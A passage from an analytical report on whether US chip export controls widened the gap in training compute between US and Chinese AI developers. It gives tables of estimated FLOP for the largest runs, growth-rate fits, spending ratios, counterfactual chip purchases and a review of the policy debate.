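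The supporter should also list acceptable excuses in advance, such as BIS granting licences for most of the affected data centres or Beijing admitting the H200s stored in Hong Kong. The prediction should also account for Chinese-made chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's founder expects Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. If models follow nine to 21 months after delivery, the first should appear between mid-2027 and autumn 2028, almost exactly when the effect of the remote-access rule is expected.

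## The size of the gap after each round

Just before the first round of controls in 2022, the largest known US training run had used three to five times as much compute as the largest known Chinese run. The ratio was about 18 at the second round in 2023, only about 2 at the end of 2024, and about 15 at the third round in 2025. In late 2026 it was 16 to 20, though no outsider has a compute figure for the newest US models. The best evidence that the gap widened comes from 2025, when models affected by the 2023 rule should have been coming out.

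### The largest runs at five dates

Most of these figures come from two Epoch AI lists. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and found 33. Its later list compares US and Chinese models up to December 2025, and the table uses that list's figures where the two disagree. The older list's grades, "high-precision" and "low-precision", match the newer list's "confident" and "likely" for most models that appear on both lists, so the table uses the newer terms.

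| Date | Largest known US run | Largest known Chinese run | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | PaLM, April 2022: 2.5 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021: 4.7–9.4 × 10²³ (calculated) | 3–5 |
| October 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023: 2.1 × 10²⁵ (likely) | Hunyuan, September 2023: 1.2 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | 18 |
| End of 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023: 5.0 × 10²⁵ (likely) | Doubao-pro, 2024: 2.5 × 10²⁵ (confident) | 2 |
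| April 2025 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 3.8 × 10²⁶ (likely) | Doubao-pro | 15 |
| Late 2026 | Grok 4, July 2025: 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Doubao-pro, or Kimi K3, July 2026: 1.0–3.1 × 10²⁵ (calculated) | 16–20 |

The calculated figures estimate training compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens. Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from Baidu and the Peng Cheng Laboratory, has 260 billion parameters, and the table assumes it was trained on between 300 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 600 billion. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, a better documented Chinese model of the time, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, an eighth of PaLM's total.

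When Tencent launched Hunyuan, it said the model had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token, its training compute was at least 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ratio is at most 18.

The ratio rose from 3–5 to 18 mostly because of GPT-4, which used eight times as much training compute as PaLM. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, so the US increase came before the first round of controls. For 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, no US developer released a model known to have used more compute. Meanwhile, ByteDance's Doubao-pro used about 20 times as much as Hunyuan, so the ratio fell to 2. Then in February 2025, xAI and OpenAI each released a model trained with about seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra.

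These ratios are imprecise. If the errors are independent, dividing a "likely" estimate by a "confident" one gives a ratio accurate to within a factor of about 13, so the ratio of 15 in April 2025 could be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 200. The pattern across many models is more reliable than any one row.

Comparing when each country first passed a given level of training compute uses more models and doesn't require an assumed growth rate. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. The first Chinese model on Epoch AI's list to do so was Zhipu's GLM-4, ten months later in January 2024. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and 21 months later no Chinese model was known to have reached that level. By this measure, China's lag has at least doubled, unless a Chinese company has done a very large training run whose size no one has estimated.

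### How solid the largest estimates are

Several other runs could have been in the table:

| Model | Release | FLOP | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
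| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |

GLM-4-Plus has a higher compute estimate than Doubao-pro, but Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated all three individual Chinese models in the test: DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.9 and Qwen2 by 1.1. Dividing the GLM-4-Plus estimate by the average of these three errors, about 2.1, gives 1.7 × 10²⁵. Doubao-pro is the safer choice for the largest Chinese run because Epoch AI calculated its compute from its parameters and training data.

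The weakest US estimate is the one for GPT-4.5. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also based on benchmark scores, and later raised the estimate sixfold. With the older figure and without Grok 3, the ratio in April 2025 would have been 2.6, hardly more than at the end of 2024.

But the estimate for Grok 3 fits what is known about its hardware. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, xAI's Colossus 1 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, five months before the release. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, almost exactly the later estimate for Grok 3. The older estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁶, so it changed much less than the one for GPT-4.5. It is therefore hard to doubt that the largest US run jumped in size in early 2025, even if GPT-4.5 was smaller than Epoch AI now thinks.

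### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, gives the total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model card, also called *Kimi K3*, puts the active parameters at 104 billion. Neither gives the number of training tokens, so the compute depends on an assumption:

| Assumed tokens | Reason for the assumption | Training compute | Grok 4 divided by Kimi K3 |
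| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 trillion | As many as Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 52 |
| 30.5 trillion | As many as Kimi K2.5 in total | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 26 |
| 50 trillion | Well above any recent Chinese model with a known count | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 16 |

The middle row seems most likely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion tokens on top of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot had used for *Kimi K2*. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, and Meituan used more than 35 trillion for LongCat 2.0. Moonshot would be unlikely to train a much bigger model on half as much data as its predecessor.

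On the middle assumption, K3 took about six times as much compute as K2, released a year earlier. That growth is faster than the Chinese trend and slightly faster than the worldwide one. K3 also took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mainly because it has more than twice as many active parameters. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as a deliberate choice. Moonshot argues in its technical report that developers of open models have neglected larger pre-training runs and will fall further behind closed models unless they return to them.

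Even so, K3 may not be the largest Chinese run. It would need about 40 trillion tokens to match Doubao-pro, a model from 2024. If K3 was trained on fewer, the largest known Chinese run has not grown in about two years. This is why the main table gives a ratio of 16 to 20 for late 2026 rather than 16 to 52.

These figures leave out post-training, which was substantial. According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then combined their abilities in K3. The figures are also a limited guide to how good the model is. Moonshot reports that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did, so a run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older methods.

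### US runs since Grok 4

Epoch AI's summary of its findings from around September 2026 still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. This may only reflect how little US companies disclose. The later Epoch AI comparison has no compute figure for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

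Larger runs are possible. The largest data centre in the same summary, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If Anthropic used all of it for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run could reach 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times Grok 4's total and about 100 times Doubao-pro's. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

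The most specific public hint is Elon Musk's claim, discussed in *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong, that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2. But the total number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. If the 10-trillion-parameter model used the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi K3, about 370 billion would be active. Pre-training it on 50 trillion tokens would then take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a quarter of Grok 4's total training compute.

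There are also reasons to think US developers slowed the growth of their largest runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that the large companies were using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods. Companies that saw this may have decided another giant run was a poor use of their chips.

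The true ratio in late 2026 could therefore be anywhere from about 16 to well over 100. The lower end is right only if no US company has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 in the 17 months since its release. That seems unlikely given how much computing power these companies have added, but nobody has published an estimate of a larger training run.

### What the growth rates imply

The fitted trends are less sensitive to a single giant run. With the growth rates from Epoch AI's January 2025 analysis, 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere, the ratio has grown about 1.7-fold a year since late 2021. Epoch AI also estimated that China would need about two years to reach the level of the others, which puts the ratio in January 2025 at 2.9², or about 8.4. Working backwards and forwards from there gives a ratio for each date. The last column does the same with Epoch AI's alternative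 fit, in which the rates are 3.5 and 4.3 and China needs a year and a half:

| Date | Preferred fit | Alternative fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| October 2023 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| January 2025 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| July 2026, if the trends continued | 18 | 9 |

The trend lines and the largest runs give fairly similar estimates of the gap for October 2022 and 2026, but different ones in between. GPT-4 was far above the trend for its time, which made the gap look unusually large in 2023. The gap looked unusually small at the end of 2024 because Doubao-pro was well above the Chinese trend and no US developer had recently released a bigger model.

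From the first rule to January 2025, the ratio grew threefold under the preferred fit and 1.6-fold under the alternative. It doubled in the version that uses only the largest model in each group, with growth rates of 3.1 and 4.2. The gap grew in every version, but it had already been growing for a year before the first rule.

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked at the gap again and wrote that it had grown, "though not dramatically so". That is compatible with growth of 1.7 times a year. Continuing the preferred trend from January 2025 to April 2026 takes the ratio from 8.4 to 16, a doubling that is barely visible on a chart where each step up is a factor of ten. Dividing Grok 4's training compute by Doubao-pro's gives a similar ratio of 20.

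The same article's guess is that the gap in companies' total compute hasn't changed much, and that this is why Chinese models have stayed about equally far behind US ones in capability. That inference is weak, because Chinese models could have kept pace while the compute gap widened if their developers relied more over time on training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The article itself argues that this method may cut the compute a company needs several-fold. Its evidence on total compute is also thin, by its own account.

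### With and without Grok and Doubao

Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3, Grok 4 and Doubao-pro used a lot of compute for what they could do. If so, they are poor guides to what the leading developers needed. One test is to compare the five largest known runs in each country instead of only the largest, then repeat the comparison without Grok or Doubao models. Epoch AI's database also uses five as its cutoff for frontier models.

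The table gives the ratio between the geometric means of the two groups of five. The geometric mean is useful when numbers differ by large factors, because one very large run can't dominate it. The calculation uses 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Kimi K3 and leaves out models without a compute figure.

| Date | Five largest runs | Without Grok and Doubao | Largest run only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
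| April 2025 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

After the end of 2024, the gap grew tenfold for the largest run, fourfold for the five largest, and only about 1.5-fold without Grok and Doubao. The estimates are too rough to be sure of that last increase. Without xAI's models, there is no sign of further widening after April 2025, though the US models missing from the data probably matter most for that period.

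Another test compares the models that companies relied on. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, OpenAI's main model was GPT-4o, which used about 11 times as much compute. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025. The compute figures for both US models are guesses based on little public information, so this is at most weak evidence that the gap grew. It does suggest that the ratio of 2 at the end of 2024 came from a few unusually large Chinese runs, since the best-known Chinese models of the time were much further behind in compute.

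### Final runs and total compute

A company's largest run is becoming a worse guide to how much compute it has. OpenAI is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. In that year OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, whose final run used only about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Final runs also understated OpenAI's lead over MiniMax in Denain and Wu's comparison, where the lead in research compute was larger.

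Comparable estimates exist for China as a whole, but not for individual Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. It also estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, which puts that total at about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI alone had.

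Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises their total to about 3 million. The five leading US developers together had 6.1 million, about twice as many. The ratio between the leading developers in each country would be larger, because the Chinese total covers every company and every use, including video recommendations and online shopping, while the US total covers only five AI developers. Spending figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that the ratio is much larger for start-ups.

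Changes in the total gap are harder to measure because there is no good Chinese figure for 2023. OpenAI's compute increased 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. For China, ChinaTalk's count of 237,500 A800s and H800s gives a rough starting point. Depending on the mix, those chips had the computing power of 75,000 to 237,500 H100s. Growth from there to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be 12-fold to 37-fold. The true growth was lower, because China also had A100s, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips in 2023. Chinese companies as a whole may have roughly kept pace with OpenAI or fallen somewhat behind.

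Comparing single data centres gives a similar impression. The largest US site had the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, about 16 times as much as Huawei's Horinger site had that month. By August 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about a ninth of New Carlisle. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the power of Colossus 2, a 14-fold gap. The computing power of the largest US site has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and Horinger grew at about the same rate. But Horinger is only one site, and Chinese developers can train at rented sites in Malaysia that may be better suited to large runs.

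### A verdict for each round

The date of a rule turns out to be a poor baseline, because any effect takes at least nine months or so to show and the largest US run can change a lot in that time. A better test compares the gap when an effect could first have appeared with the gap at the end of the expected window, or now if the window is still open. The table gives the ratio between the largest known runs:

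| Round | At the rule date | When an effect could first appear | End of the window, or latest | Did the gap widen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 3–5 | 22–45 (May 2023) | 2 (November 2024) | Undetermined |
| October 2023 | 18 | 2–4 (July 2024) | 20 (January 2026) | Wider |
| April 2025 | 15 | 20 (January 2026) | 16–20 (December 2026) | Undetermined |

**October 2022.** The largest runs and the trend lines give conflicting evidence about the size of the gap. The ratio between the largest US and Chinese runs was very high in May 2023 because GPT-4 had just come out. It then fell steeply as Chinese developers scaled up, and by the end of the window it was lower than before the rule. The trend lines show the gap widening throughout, at the same pace as in the year before the rule. Neither method shows the gap starting to grow faster, so its pace could reasonably be called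 unchanged, but the evidence conflicts too much to support a verdict on its size.

**October 2023.** The gap almost certainly widened during this window. In July 2024 the ratio was about 4 if GLM-4 was the largest Chinese model, or 2 if Doubao-pro already counts, and by January 2026 it was 20. The gap also widened when measured by the five largest runs, and no Chinese developer is known to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, which two US companies passed in February 2025. The main reason for caution is that the widening is much smaller without Grok and Doubao. The ratio was already 18 on the date of the rule, but comparing only that date with January 2026 gives GPT-4 too much weight, because the gap had narrowed a great deal before the rule could have affected released models.

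**April 2025.** Going by known runs, the gap has not changed since this window opened, though Kimi K3 may have narrowed it slightly if Moonshot used more than 40 trillion tokens. The window stays open until July 2027, and the US figure in the ratio comes from a July 2025 model, so a single reliable estimate for a 2026 US flagship could change this conclusion. If the largest US run has reached 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount New Carlisle could perform in 100 days, the ratio is now between 77 and 96, and the gap has widened at least fourfold since January 2026.

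It is too early to judge the remote-access rule of November 2026, whose effect could first appear in June 2027. The ratio of 16 to 20, the obvious baseline, may already be several times too low, so testing the rule's effect will require better estimates of the US training runs that came before it.

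## How much of the gap the controls explain

Chinese companies would probably have trailed US ones in computing power even without export controls, because they spent much less on chips. If they had spent the same amount as they actually did but had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, the US lead in total AI compute would have been roughly 4 to 6 to 1, instead of about 7 to 1. The controls made more difference to the largest training runs. A company like Alibaba could have afforded such a run, but could not easily have done it on the chips it could legally install in China.

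### A slowdown that began before the first rule

In Epoch AI's preferred trend, growth in Chinese training compute slows in October 2021, a year before the first round of controls. Chinese companies could buy the A100, then Nvidia's best chip, until August 2022, so the chip controls can't have started the slowdown.

The exact month is uncertain. Epoch AI found another version with a slightly better BIC score, in which Chinese compute jumps in April 2021 and then grows 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI passed over the best-scoring version only for one within 2 points of it, so the odds favour the April 2021 version by at most e^(2/2), or about 2.7 to 1. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, and both dates are well before October 2022. Epoch AI also tested later months, which fitted less well, though perhaps only slightly.

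Secrecy probably explains little of the apparent slowdown in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) recorded fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 and suggests that owners published less because of US restrictions, but its coverage stayed between 10% and 20% of China's total computing performance. Growth more likely slowed because Chinese developers had been catching up from a low base, and that kind of growth slows as followers approach the leaders. This is a guess, since a trend line doesn't show causes.

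The early break in the trend doesn't rule out an effect from the controls either. The fit allows for only one change of slope, and Chinese training compute might have grown faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 if the H100 had been on sale in China. If the controls prevented that acceleration, their effect would not appear as a change of slope.

The trend limits how much of the gap the controls can explain up to January 2025. On the preferred fit, the ratio of US to Chinese training compute was already about 6.5 in July 2024, when the October 2023 rule could first have affected released models. By January 2025 it was 8.4. Even if the rule caused all of that growth, it accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The 2022 rule can't add much, because the H800 replaced the chips that rule blocked.

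If the old trend had continued, the gap would have grown about 2.2-fold between the end of 2024 and July 2026. The ratio between the five largest known runs in each country grew fourfold, but only 1.5-fold without the Grok and Doubao models, so the gap grew faster than the trend only if those models are included.

### The difference in spending

Estimates of how much more US companies spend than Chinese companies depend on what is counted. The figures below come from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (based on public reports), Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, a Goldman Sachs forecast cited in DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, and Stanford University data reported by Futurism.

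| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI chips, 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 4 |
| One large company's capital spending per year | Microsoft, about $80 billion (2025) | Alibaba, about $18 billion (average of a three-year plan) | 4.5 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | $650 billion (four companies' plans for 2026) | $70 billion (2025 forecast) | 9 |
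| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $258.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 21 |

The first row is the most relevant to training compute. The third compares different years, and the last excludes large companies' investment in their own data centres. US developers also earn far more revenue, as Freedom Frequency's *America and China* points out, and can spend it on researchers and chips, so the gap may sustain itself.

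In Epoch AI's preferred fit, training compute outside China grew at the same rate throughout, so the gap began to widen in 2021 because China's growth slowed. Faster US spending can't explain why the widening began then.

The controls also affect Chinese budgets. A company that expects to be refused chips has less reason to set money aside for data centres, as Alibaba suggested when the remote-access rule took effect. Treating the whole difference in spending as a separate cause therefore understates the effect of the controls.

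### Beijing's limits and efficient designs

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* links this to a directive from Beijing in January. Nvidia's accounts for those months support Lutnick's statement, although he had an interest in blaming Beijing because his department had approved the sales.

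*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the US policy institute IAPS, estimates that exporting the maximum the US rule allowed would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. Nvidia had delivered perhaps 80,000 H200s by late October.

But Beijing's limits can explain very little of the gap measured so far. Models trained on H200s bought in early 2026 would only have begun to appear towards the end of the year. The earlier refusal of the H20 mostly affected inference.

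The effect of efficient designs is harder to assess. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that efficiency was a much more central part of research at Chinese companies than at US ones. His examples include storing each of a model's parameters in only 4 bits, as Alibaba and Moonshot have done. That mainly lowers the cost of running a model, whereas mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the compute needed for training.

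A developer with plenty of chips can use a more efficient method to train a better model with the same compute, rather than to make the training run smaller. Efficiency therefore explains small runs only if the developer is content with a given level of quality or has no more chips to use.

Chinese developers can save compute by training on the answers of US models, which is usually called distillation. The leading US developers can't do the same because they have no better models to copy. Distillation may be one reason small training runs were enough to produce competitive models, though Epoch AI doubts it can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage.

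### Small runs by choice or from scarcity

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the best-known statement on chip scarcity in 2024, before the release of V3. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and he blamed the bans on advanced chips instead, in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Liang had some incentive to say this, since scarcity makes his company's results look more impressive. But DeepSeek later gave the same explanation for the size of its H800 cluster in a technical paper.

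Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said his own side was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which left little for research. The upper figure is hard to believe for Alibaba as a whole, though it may be closer to the truth for Lin's own team. A hundredth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's budget could buy far more than that.

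Lin was also speaking a month after the US government agreed to allow H200 sales, while the Chinese government was telling companies to hold off on buying them. Any Chinese developer who wanted those chips had a reason to stress the shortage.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. Epoch AI quotes him in its discussion of compute, but the reason he gave was that US companies had many unreleased models, so his remark is weak evidence about chips. It is more credible as a warning about the overall gap, because Zhipu listed its shares that month and gained nothing from bad news.

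Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but said Chinese researchers were very good at getting the most out of a few GPUs. He also said they lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next approach. A lack of risk-taking would contribute to the gap even if China had more chips.

Feith, who supports the controls, cites Chinese executives' complaints as confirmation that compute is China's main weakness. The complaints deserve some weight, particularly from people who would rather look strong to investors and recruits. But a chip shortage doesn't prove that chips limited the size of any particular training run. DeepSeek, for example, could have trained V3 for several times as long on the same chips. A shortage probably limits experiments and service to users first, as Lin described, and the company then chooses a modest final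 run to keep those going.

AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused. That is hard to reconcile with a general chip shortage, but China could still have lacked enough good chips in one place. State-backed companies had built many medium-sized data centres that were too unreliable for large AI services.

### The late models of November 2026

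The remote-access rule has made the causes harder to separate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One source attributed the delay partly to US companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused the original delay, but the source said it could push the release into 2027.

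Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast is better evidence that rented chips matter to its training, though it describes the worst case. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek had begun to cap free users' daily use and cut off long conversations. All of this shows companies short of compute, but a model can be late for several reasons, and its release date doesn't measure the compute used to train it.

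### What Chinese budgets could have bought

A simple counterfactual keeps Chinese spending as it was and changes only the chips on sale. It needs a price for each unit of training speed:

| Chip | Assumed price | Training speed in H100s | Price per H100-equivalent | Chips for a run like Grok 4 in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 | 980,000, for $11.8 billion |
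| H100 | $30,000 | 1 | $30,000 | 146,000, for $4.4 billion |
| B300 | $40,000 | 2.5 | $16,000 | 58,000, for $2.3 billion |

These prices exclude servers, networks and buildings. Including them would make the H20 look even worse, because a buyer needs so many more H20s for the same compute. The comparison may overstate the B300's advantage over the older chips, since IFP estimates that Blackwell clusters are only about 1.5 times as cost-effective for training as H200 clusters.

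Chinese companies spent about $16.6 billion on roughly 1.4 million H20s between the start of 2024 and the April 2025 ban. For training, those chips are equivalent to 207,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 553,000 H100s, a difference of 346,000.

Chinese companies also had about $10.5 billion of H20 orders or expected purchases that Nvidia could not fill after the ban. That money would have bought B300s equivalent to another 656,000 H100s. This second step is less certain, because the companies may have spent some of the money on Huawei chips, smuggled chips or rentals, which the calculation already counts.

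ChinaTalk estimates that the chips physically in China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The first step raises that total 1.2-fold, and both steps together raise it 1.6-fold. The US lead in total compute, 7.2 to 1, would then have been about 6 to 1 with the first step or 4.6 to 1 with both. The reported fourfold difference in chip spending implies a similar ratio, since with equal prices and access the two countries' purchases would also have differed fourfold.

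Accounting for limited chip supply changes the result only a little. If three-quarters of China's extra chips had been taken from US customers, the kind of displacement IFP expected in 2026, the lower figure would fall from 4.6 to 4.4.

The assumption of a fixed budget matters much more. If Chinese companies had doubled their spending on chips because they could buy better ones, the US lead would have fallen to between 2:1 and 3:1. Liang's remark suggests that at least DeepSeek would have spent more.

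How much of the gap in the largest training runs the controls explain depends on the company. Buying enough H100s for a run like Grok 4's would have taken a quarter of Alibaba's average planned annual spending. Buying enough H20s would have taken two-thirds of it and required nearly all the H20s Nvidia made in 2024. Alibaba could therefore have afforded such a run, but the controls made it impractical on chips installed in China. It is unclear whether Alibaba would have wanted one, since few US companies have trained a model that large.

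Zhipu could not have afforded to rent 146,000 H100s for 100 days in either case. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $700 million, over three times what the company spent on all its research compute between July 2024 and June 2025.

Published counterfactuals usually find a bigger effect because they assume Chinese companies could buy many more chips. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considered exports of three million H200s, which would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $90 billion, more than Goldman Sachs expected Chinese cloud companies to invest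 in total in 2025. These scenarios are useful as upper limits, but they assume budgets that Chinese companies may not have had and approval from Beijing that they didn't get.

### What econometric studies have measured

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) is the most detailed study of US export controls and Chinese company finances, and it covers the Entity List. It used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in companies after they were added to the list with the change in unlisted companies over the same period. It found that listing cut revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency.

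Those are large effects, but the US government picks companies for the list deliberately, so they may already have been on a different trend from unlisted companies. The researchers also could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate, which would make its losses look bigger than they were. The same method can't be used for the chip thresholds, because they apply to every company in China and leave no unaffected Chinese developer for comparison.

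Albertson and colleagues also review innovation studies, one of which found that exposure to a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses raised Chinese companies' research spending by roughly 50%. Several others found that companies patented more after being listed. These findings support the view that controls provoke more effort, but spending more on research doesn't provide more chips.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studies AI more directly. It compares how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects to modify them before and after major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, for projects associated with China, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The paper also finds that Chinese research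 shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 controls.

The study reports associations, which other events could have produced. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rule, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers a particular reason to turn to open models. The study also doesn't measure training compute.

One could try a similar comparison on training runs, but there are too few of them. Suppose that ten Chinese models came out in the 18 months before a rule took effect and ten in the 18 months after, and that a typical model lies a factor of 2 above or below the trend. The standard error of each growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, is then about:

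ln 2 / (√10 × 0.43) ≈ 0.51

Here 0.43 is the spread of the release dates in years. The 95% margin for the difference between two such rates is about 1.4, or a factor of 4, so a fall in Chinese growth from 2.9-fold a year to zero could go undetected. Adding US models as a comparison group would widen the margin, and would also be misleading if the export controls had freed chips for US companies.

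### The main positions and the replies to them

Many supporters say the controls work slowly. In the spring of 2025, Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match US ones that year, but argued that China would still have too little compute to experiment and deploy AI as widely as the US.

The best reply to Heim is that the promised disadvantage has been slow to arrive. A Lawfare article argues that three years of restrictions opened no lasting gap, and notes that Chinese open models had reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But this argument is about quality and popularity, and the gap in training compute did widen. Heavy use abroad also doesn't show that China has enough compute, because anyone, including US cloud companies, can run an open model on their own chips. The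 reply doesn't refute Heim's position, but the widening gap isn't enough to confirm it, because lower spending would also widen it.

Opponents argue that the controls spurred China to become more efficient and to make its own chips. Brookings made the efficiency argument after DeepSeek's success. Castro (2026), who heads a think tank whose supporters include corporations, also argues that the policy has backfired in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. RAND replies that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so US companies can apply them on far more hardware.

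The argument about domestic chips is stronger. According to Eye on China, the share of AI chips that China supplies itself rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder is leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to exceed 70%. The controls almost certainly helped Huawei find customers. But the domestic share also rises when the best foreign chips can no longer be bought, even if domestic output stays the same. AI Frontiers argues that without the separate restrictions on chipmaking machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If that is even partly right, US policy as a whole has reduced China's chip production.

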